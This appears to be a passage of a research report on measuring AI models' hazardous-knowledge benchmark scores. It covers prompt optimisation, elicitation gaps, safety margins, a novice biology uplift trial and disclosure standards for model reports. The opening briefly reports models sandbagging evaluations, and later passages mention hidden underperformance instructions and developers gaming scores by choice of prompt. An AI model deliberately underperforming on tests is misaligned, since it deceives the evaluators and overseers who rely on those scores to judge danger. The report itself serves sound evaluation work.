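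An evaluator could instead argue that the model is unlikely to sandbag. In its post, Redwood Research considered models at the time too weak to sandbag in a targeted way. That has become harder to assume since *Propensities Please*, in which a model often sandbagged after reading only that evaluators would treat high performance as a sign of danger.

### A threshold example

In a hypothetical example, a developer's policy sets the threshold for concern at 70% on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. On 300 held-out questions, a model scores 66% with the baseline prompt and 72% with an optimised prompt (95% interval: 67% to 77%).

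The 66% is useful for comparing the model with others tested in the same way, but it doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. Its interval runs from about 61% to 71%, so the true accuracy could be 70% even with the baseline prompt. The result with the optimised prompt also suggests that 66% understates what the model can do.

The 72% is the better estimate of the model's ability. If we ignore any earlier evidence about the model, the probability that its true accuracy with this prompt exceeds the 70% threshold is about 78%. The model has therefore likely crossed the threshold, but the evidence doesn't meet the usual 95% standard. The evaluator can claim with confidence only that the model can reach about 67%.

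The decision then depends on the burden of proof. The developer can proceed as before if the policy requires proof that the model has crossed the threshold, but must add safeguards or test further if it requires proof that the model hasn't. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for proper elicitation and an analysis that accounts for statistical uncertainty. Both policies could meet that standard and still lead to opposite decisions about this model. For a test of severe harm, the second policy seems better, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model usually does more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

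Neither policy accounts for elicitation methods that nobody has tried yet. A safety margin does so by triggering safeguards at a score below the level of concern. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommends such a margin because later techniques may make a model more capable than it was when tested. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code for AI developers requires a margin that accounts for gaps in the developers' evaluations.

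The developer could base the margin on the elicitation gap, which is six points in this example. Suppose the same kind of search had raised the scores of five earlier models by two to eight points. The developer could start with the cheaper baseline test for the next model and run a full search if it scored above 62%, which is 70% minus the largest gap. Allowing another five points for sampling error would lower that trigger to 57%.

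Five models are too few to give a reliable worst case, and the gap can depend heavily on the type of model. In Aali and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, the gap was almost 24 points for Qwen3 4B and just over one point for o3-mini.

The gap covers only the search that the evaluator ran. How the score levels off as the search continues gives a rough idea of what remains. Suppose the best prompt scores 69% after 1,000 runs, 71% after 2,000 and 72% after 4,000. The last doubling added half as much as the one before. If this pattern continued, all further doublings together would add

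½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 point.

If each doubling of the search instead kept adding a full point, ten times as much search would add 3.3 points. A cautious evaluator would use this larger figure and add about 5.5 points for sampling error. The model would then count as below the 70% threshold only if it scored about 61% or less with its optimised prompt.

This calculation has two weaknesses. On 300 questions, differences of one or two points could easily be noise, so the evaluator would need to average the scores from several searches at each budget. And a flat curve shows only that this optimiser has stopped finding improvements. GPT-4 Turbo's jump came from a change of method, which an evaluator could not have predicted from the old method's curve.

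### Matching the effort to the attacker

How hard an evaluator should search depends on who might misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors differ in their technical skill, their computing resources, and the specialist knowledge they need to write prompts and judge the answers. A developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists prompt optimisation as an elicitation method and bases the amount of effort on the resources of the relevant actors. The assessment gave this part of the framework 75% and asked for more detail on the resources the developer assumes those actors have.

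Almost anyone with some programming skill can run a prompt search, since it costs little and requires only query access to the model. An evaluator who tests only the baseline prompt therefore assumes a very limited attacker.

Fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a training service from the developer. It is clearly relevant to open-weight models, and to closed models if the developer sells such a service or a thief could obtain the weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. Evaluators probably can't match a state's resources, although Barnett and Thiergart point out that a state may find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to spend heavily on extracting knowledge from a model that doesn't far exceed human abilities.

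Evaluators who can fine-tune the model, or use a version without safety training, may get more out of it than attackers who can only send queries. This advantage lasts only while the weights stay secure. Evaluators also have an answer key, which their optimiser can use to score prompts. A novice who wants help with a real project often can't judge whether an answer is right. A prompt tuned on a multiple-choice benchmark may not help much with such a project, especially if it raised the score mainly by getting the model to state its chosen letter clearly.

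### Elicitation compared with training

The UK AISI page says that research shows elicitation can improve performance as much as increasing training compute between five and twenty times. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The figures match those of Davidson and colleagues, whose 2023 paper is probably the source. They define the compute-equivalent gain as

CEG = C′ / C,

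where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute that would be needed to reach the same score without the improvement. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20.

Davidson and colleagues used only other researchers' published results to calculate the gains from tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning data. Only two of the techniques in their main table changed the prompt, and one of those was adding solved examples. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 given solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. The larger model had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in compute. On two other benchmarks, it was equivalent to only about a twofold increase.

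The other technique, step-by-step reasoning, had a gain of about 9 on two sets of maths problems. Davidson and colleagues say this is an overestimate, because the larger model in the comparison had too little training for its size. They found much smaller gains with more recent models. A gain can also be large because extra training barely raises scores on a particular benchmark, rather than because the technique raises them a lot.

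None of this work tested automated prompt search or measured hazardous knowledge. Current reasoning models also work step by step by default, so their baseline scores already include some of the benefit. The review is good evidence that elicitation, broadly defined, can matter a great deal, but it gives no reason to assume that a prompt optimiser would raise WMDP scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute.

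### Novices in a laboratory

Measuring how much a model knows doesn't establish how much it would help someone cause harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, similarly recommends asking what risk a model adds beyond the tools a malicious actor already has.

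Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks modelled on the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

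Four of the 77 novices with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had chosen the models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks, although WMDP wasn't among those they used. Access to these high-scoring models therefore didn't lead to more novices completing the work.

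With only nine completions in total, however, the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the low rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the completion rate or more than doubled it.

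Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

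Poor elicitation may explain some of the result. Participants had only four hours of training in using models. They got useful instructions for cell culture but struggled with cloning, for which the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and materials. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants probably also lacked physical skills, which better prompts can't supply.

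The trial provides little evidence of how much newer models would help. Participants began with models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the trial's last weeks. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could help most with the cloning task, where many participants got stuck. Users may also have become better at working with models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. But they provided a laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attempt would be harder than the trial.

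### The case for precaution

Some people would act on high knowledge scores without waiting for better evidence. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. Evidence on how much models help novices fits that description. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and these did not rule out a large effect.

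The case for precaution can be written as a comparison of costs. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the probability that the model would contribute to a disaster without them, r is the share of that risk they remove, L is the loss from the disaster and c is the cost of the safeguards. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost and the safeguards remove half the risk, p has to be only 0.02% to justify them. No exam, and no trial with 153 people, could show that the probability is lower than that.

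The weakest part of this argument is r. Anyone can already download models that score above 80% on WMDP's biology questions, so restricting one more model with a similar score may remove very little risk. Meta and Reflection rely on this kind of comparison. The case for precaution is stronger when a model clearly outperforms those already available, or when it can carry out practical tasks that WMDP doesn't cover.

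If developers compare each model only with existing ones, risk can build up unnoticed, because each release adds little when it is only slightly more capable than the last. Developers can limit this by also comparing new models with a fixed level of capability. A high score would then be a reason to run more expensive tests, such as practical tasks or trials with users, and to keep safeguards in place until the results arrive.

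## How model reports should state elicitation

Outsiders usually learn a model's WMDP score from the developer's model report. To judge whether the score understates the model's knowledge, they need to know which prompt produced it and how hard the evaluators looked for a better one. Evaluators can reasonably use one prompt, the best prompt they can find, or a large set of prompts. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their methods.

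### One prompt, the best prompt or many

Let s(m, p) be the accuracy that model m would have on new questions with prompt p. An evaluator can estimate s(m, p₀) by giving every model the same baseline prompt p₀, or s(m, p̂ₘ) by running a separate search for each model and using the prompt p̂ₘ it returns. By testing many prompts, the evaluator can estimate how s(m, p) varies across a set of reasonable wordings.

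A single fixed prompt takes few resources, lets anyone repeat the test, and prevents the developer from picking a convenient wording. If two models score differently, readers can rule out that the evaluator simply tried more prompts on one of them. However, the same wording can suit one model and hinder another enough to change their ranking.

People who want a model's help with something harmful will not keep to a benchmark's wording. They can try other prompts until one works, so optimising the prompt separately for each model comes closest to measuring the help they would get. Evaluators already adapt other settings to the model, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Meta used each developer's recommended settings, so on WMDP it ran Llama 4 Maverick at a temperature of 0, Qwen3-Coder at 0.7 and gpt-oss-120b at 1.0. But an optimised score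 depends on the search as well as the model, and a better optimiser or a larger search budget could produce a different figure.

The spread of scores over many prompts shows how far to trust any single score, but running every question under every prompt takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Multi-Prompt Evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that runs only some of the questions under each prompt and uses a statistical model to estimate the rest. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the spread over 100 prompts with about as much compute as running two prompts in full. The spread still depends on which prompts the evaluator chooses. A hundred light rewordings of one instruction will probably give similar scores, even if a very different prompt would score much higher.

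The choice of system prompt can change the conclusion of a model report. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, an exam about laboratory work with dangerous microbes, Meta's Code World Model scored 29.4% with its default system prompt and 34.0% with the best of the six that Meta tried. The lowest score was 28.9%. Meta reports that human experts scored 31.0%, so the model scored below them with its default prompt and above them with the best one. Neither ranking is reliable, because the exam has only 100 questions and Meta puts the uncertainty in the model's score at almost eight points either way. The 34.0% is also probably slightly too high, because it is the best of six results on the same questions.

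A model report can include all three kinds of result, so that readers can use the fixed-prompt score to compare models, the optimised score to judge a model against a danger threshold, and the spread to see how much the prompt's wording affects the score. A developer who can produce only two should report the fixed and optimised scores, because the difference between them is the elicitation gap.

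### STREAM and the reports of spring 2025

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports. After consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, they chose 28 criteria in six categories: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and marking, elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison such as a human score, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

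Under the three elicitation criteria, a model report must:

- specify the exact model version or versions tested;
- specify which safety measures were active during testing, and any adaptations to elicitation;
- describe the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail".

Three further criteria require the report to give representative statistics for the scores (such as the mean or maximum), a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions. A WMDP score under a second prompt would be an example of the last.

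The model version matters because developers often test a model before they finish training it. To earn even partial credit, a developer must state whether any tested version was identical to the released one and which safeguards were in place. If the evaluators tested only an earlier version, full credit requires an estimate of how its capabilities differ from the released model's.

One of the construction criteria, which also affects optimised prompts, requires evaluators to disclose and briefly justify any departure from the method that a benchmark's designers recommend. The model report itself must contain all the information, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

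McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer who tried one weak prompt and described it fully could therefore do well on the elicitation criteria, though readers could at least see that the prompt was weak.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so the paper counts 23. For 16 of these, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly, and for eight, at least one report met it fully. None of the three reports gave full details of its elicitation.

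Coverage also varied within reports. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one exam and 8 of 22 on another. The Claude report's highest count on any exam was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. The Gemini report's count was five on two exams, one of which was WMDP.

All three assessors helped write STREAM, and the developers published their reports before it existed. For most exams, two assessors judged each criterion independently before the group settled their disagreements. The assessors also sent their findings to the developers for comment.

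Reed and colleagues give an example of how much test conditions can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on a virology exam in a format where the model picks one correct option, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which developed the exam, recommends a harder format where the model must pick every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later.

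### The UK protocol

STREAM covers what developers disclose, while UK AISI's protocol covers how evaluators run the experiment. The protocol is a checklist for elicitation of all kinds. Its main steps, applied here to a prompt search on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, are:

1. **Establish a baseline.** The evaluator runs the benchmark's usual prompt on the same model version that the search will use.
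2. **Choose the type of analysis.** For a prompt search, this could be a question-by-question comparison of two prompts on held-out questions.
3. **Run a pilot study.** A few dozen questions can reveal a broken parser or a token limit that cuts off answers.
4. **Prevent data leakage.** The optimiser must not see the held-out questions. The evaluator also checks whether the search questions differ systematically from the held-out ones.
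5. **Fix obvious failures.** If a model gives unreadable answers, the evaluator repairs the format before crediting a new prompt with any gain.
6. **Exhaust the prompt techniques that could help.** These include asking the model to reason step by step. For other kinds of test, the evaluator also checks that the model can use its tools properly.
7. **Record positive and negative results in the same format.** This includes the searches that found nothing.

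UK AISI records negative results so that its researchers don't repeat failed experiments. Negative results would be just as useful in a public model report, where the number of failed prompts helps readers judge how much of the best prompt's lead was due to luck. The sixth step is harder to verify because evaluators can always think of another prompt. Outsiders can more easily check that an evaluator used up a budget fixed in advance.

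### European and American guidance

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risks of under-elicitation and deception by the model. They also commit to matching the elicitation that relevant malicious actors could realistically carry out. Anyone can now download a prompt optimiser, so a score from a single fixed prompt would be hard to defend under that standard.

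Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce them. Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish them in full.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, offers voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations (AI 800-2). NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, builds on that guidance in a best-practice document for third-party evaluators, which is also not binding on developers. The document is intended to give more specific advice, particularly on elicitation, and its instructions for running an evaluation include elicitation experiments.

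### What Meta and Reflection disclose

Meta lists the system prompt, sampling settings and token limit for each model it tested, and prints its six trial system prompts, so readers can repeat the comparison. But the comparison didn't include WMDP, so readers can't tell how much a different prompt would have changed the WMDP scores.

The published comparison also covers only Code World Model, and the other three models ran without a system prompt. This choice is cautious given Meta's claim that Code World Model is no more capable than models already available. If better prompts exist for the other three, Code World Model is even further behind them than the scores suggest.

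Meta also discloses that it did not test malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Readers may disagree with that assumption, especially since Meta released the weights, but they can see which kind of attacker the evaluation left out.

Two slips make Meta's results harder to check. The table of prompt results labels three of its six columns "P4", so readers have to assume the columns follow the order of the printed prompts. The number of WMDP biology questions is 1,273 in the main text and 1,283 in an appendix. Neither slip changes the conclusions, but software that recorded each run automatically would have avoided both.

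Reflection describes its chemistry prompt in words instead of printing it. It names the public software it used, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, and says it fixed the version of the question set. A reader with the same version of the software could probably recover the exact prompt. However, Reflection gives no WMDP score under any other prompt, so readers cannot estimate the elicitation gap behind Beam's 62.4%.

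### Storing every prompt with its baseline

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes software that keeps these records automatically. A team at the software company EPAM Systems built it to help businesses choose models for tasks such as moving a database to a new system. Although not designed for dangerous-capability evaluations, it addresses the same problem of comparing scores from different prompts.

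The software stores each version of a prompt with a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text, so changing even one character produces a different code. It rejects any plan to compare prompts on a model without also running the baseline prompt on that model. The proposal is to optimise the prompt for each task and record the gain over the baseline as a separate result.

Grynets and colleagues introduced these records after discovering that one of their earlier testing systems had not saved the text sent to the model, so strictly speaking, nobody could reproduce its results. Now, even if a user supplies no prompt, the software records the built-in one under its own name and hash.

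The record should also identify the system the prompt was optimised for, because a prompt that improves results on one system may not improve them on another. In one of the team's experiments, a rewritten description improved accuracy at classifying requests by 4.6 points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points on another and made no difference on a third.

The software also warns users who try to compare scores obtained under different conditions. Two scores are comparable only if they measure the same quantity on the same version of the data, with the same marking software and other fixed settings. By this rule, scores on WMDP's original question set cannot be compared with scores on the later, smaller set.

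### A minimum record

A developer could report a prompt search on a single page. The record below is for an invented model, Model Q, on an invented chemistry benchmark with 1,200 questions. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 June, identical to the released model; safety classifiers off |
| Answers | Written, one per question, up to 32,000 tokens, temperature 1.0 |
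| Data split | 100 training, 200 validation and 900 held-out questions |
| Baseline score, held-out | 68.0% (65.0 to 71.0) |
| Optimised score, held-out | 73.0% (70.1 to 75.9) |
| Gain, held-out | 5.0 points (2.7 to 7.3); 81 answers corrected, 36 spoiled |
| Validation scores | Baseline 69.0%, optimised 78.0% |
| Optimiser | GEPA, with Model Q writing the prompts |
| Metric | 1 for the correct letter; 0 for a wrong, refused or unreadable answer |
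| Search budget | 3,040 answers, fixed in advance |
| Prompts tried | 40, of which 27 failed on a small batch and 12 lost on validation |
| Repeat searches, held-out | 71.3% and 74.1% |
| Ten ordinary prompts, validation | 62.5% to 72.5%, median 68.5% |
| Refusals, held-out | Baseline 9, optimised 2 |
| Unreadable answers, held-out | Baseline 14, optimised 3 |
| Harmless control, 600 general chemistry questions | Baseline 80.0%, optimised 81.0%; gain 1.0 point (−1.1 to 3.1) |
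| Prompt text | Fingerprint published; full text held by an auditor |

Readers can use this record to test several explanations for the gain. The optimised prompt raised the score by nine points on the validation questions but only five on the held-out ones, so part of the nine-point gain was luck. Under the baseline prompt, the model gave a refusal or an unreadable answer to 23 held-out questions. Answering all 23 correctly under the optimised prompt would explain only 2.6 points of the five-point gain.

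The control score barely changed, so better exam technique is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The auditor can read the prompt to check for added chemistry facts.

The developer named the first search as the main result before running any searches, so the higher score of 74.1% from a repeat search does not replace it. The ten ordinary prompts show that a user could easily score several points below the baseline unintentionally.

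### Cost

The search in this example needed 3,040 answers, fewer than one pass through WMDP's 3,668 questions. Long reasoning increases the compute needed for each answer, but it increases the compute for an ordinary test in the same proportion. The total grows quickly if the developer also searches on a dozen comparison models. The developer could then search only on the few models that matter most to its risk rating and use the baseline prompt for the rest.

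Writing up the search should take little work, because the optimiser's log already contains most of the information needed. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM, they found that many criteria needed only a few sentences.

### Gaming by choice of prompt

A developer who wants a new model to look safe could try several prompts and publish the lowest score. It could also optimise prompts thoroughly for the comparison models and barely at all for its own, which would make the new model look less capable than it is relative to them. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests as a warning about safety evidence that companies produce themselves.

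Fixing the prompts, budget and main analysis before testing would make selective reporting harder. The developer should also search at least as hard for effective prompts for the new model as for the comparison models. Any remaining imbalance would then tend to make the new model look more capable, as in Meta's report.

These rules don't help if the developer has hidden in the system prompt an instruction to underperform, since that could lower both the baseline and optimised scores.

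### Comparability over time

Optimisers will improve, so an optimised score from 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2028. The fixed-prompt score remains comparable as long as the questions, marking software and other settings stay the same.

To compare optimised scores, the developer can retest an older model with the new optimiser. Suppose the older model scored 70% with the old optimiser, and with the new optimiser it scores 73% and the new model scores 78%. Of the eight-point gain, three points come from the better optimiser and five from the better model. This works only if the developer still has the older model, which is easy to ensure with open weights but less certain for a commercial model that the developer has withdrawn.

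Grynets and colleagues apply a similar rule to their data. When they change a dataset, they compare new results with old ones only if they have run tests that connect the two versions.

### The hazard of publishing strong prompts

Publishing a prompt that draws out hazardous knowledge could help the people the evaluation is meant to guard against. This risk is probably small for many optimised prompts, because they mainly tell the model to reason carefully and state its answer clearly. The case for withholding a prompt is much stronger if it contains hazardous facts or gets past a model's refusals.

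McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The third party then provides a statement for the model report, and the developer loses no credit under STREAM for the omission. For an optimised prompt, the statement would be most useful if the third party had read the prompt, run it on the held-out questions and obtained a similar score.

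The developer can also publish the prompt's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint computed from its text. If the auditor later receives the prompt and computes the same hash, the text has not changed since the developer published the hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the prompt from the hash if the text is unpredictable.

Short prompts are easier to expose, because an attacker could calculate the codes for millions of likely wordings and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer can add a long string of random characters before calculating the code:

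fingerprint = SHA-256(random characters + prompt).

The developer gives the random characters to the auditor along with the prompt and keeps them secret from everyone else.

A matching fingerprint confirms only that the text is the same, so the auditor still has to run the prompt to confirm the score. The developer could publish one fingerprint for the whole list of prompts it tried, to show that it has not dropped any, but it could have left some off the list before calculating the fingerprint. An auditor who suspects this would need to run a separate search.
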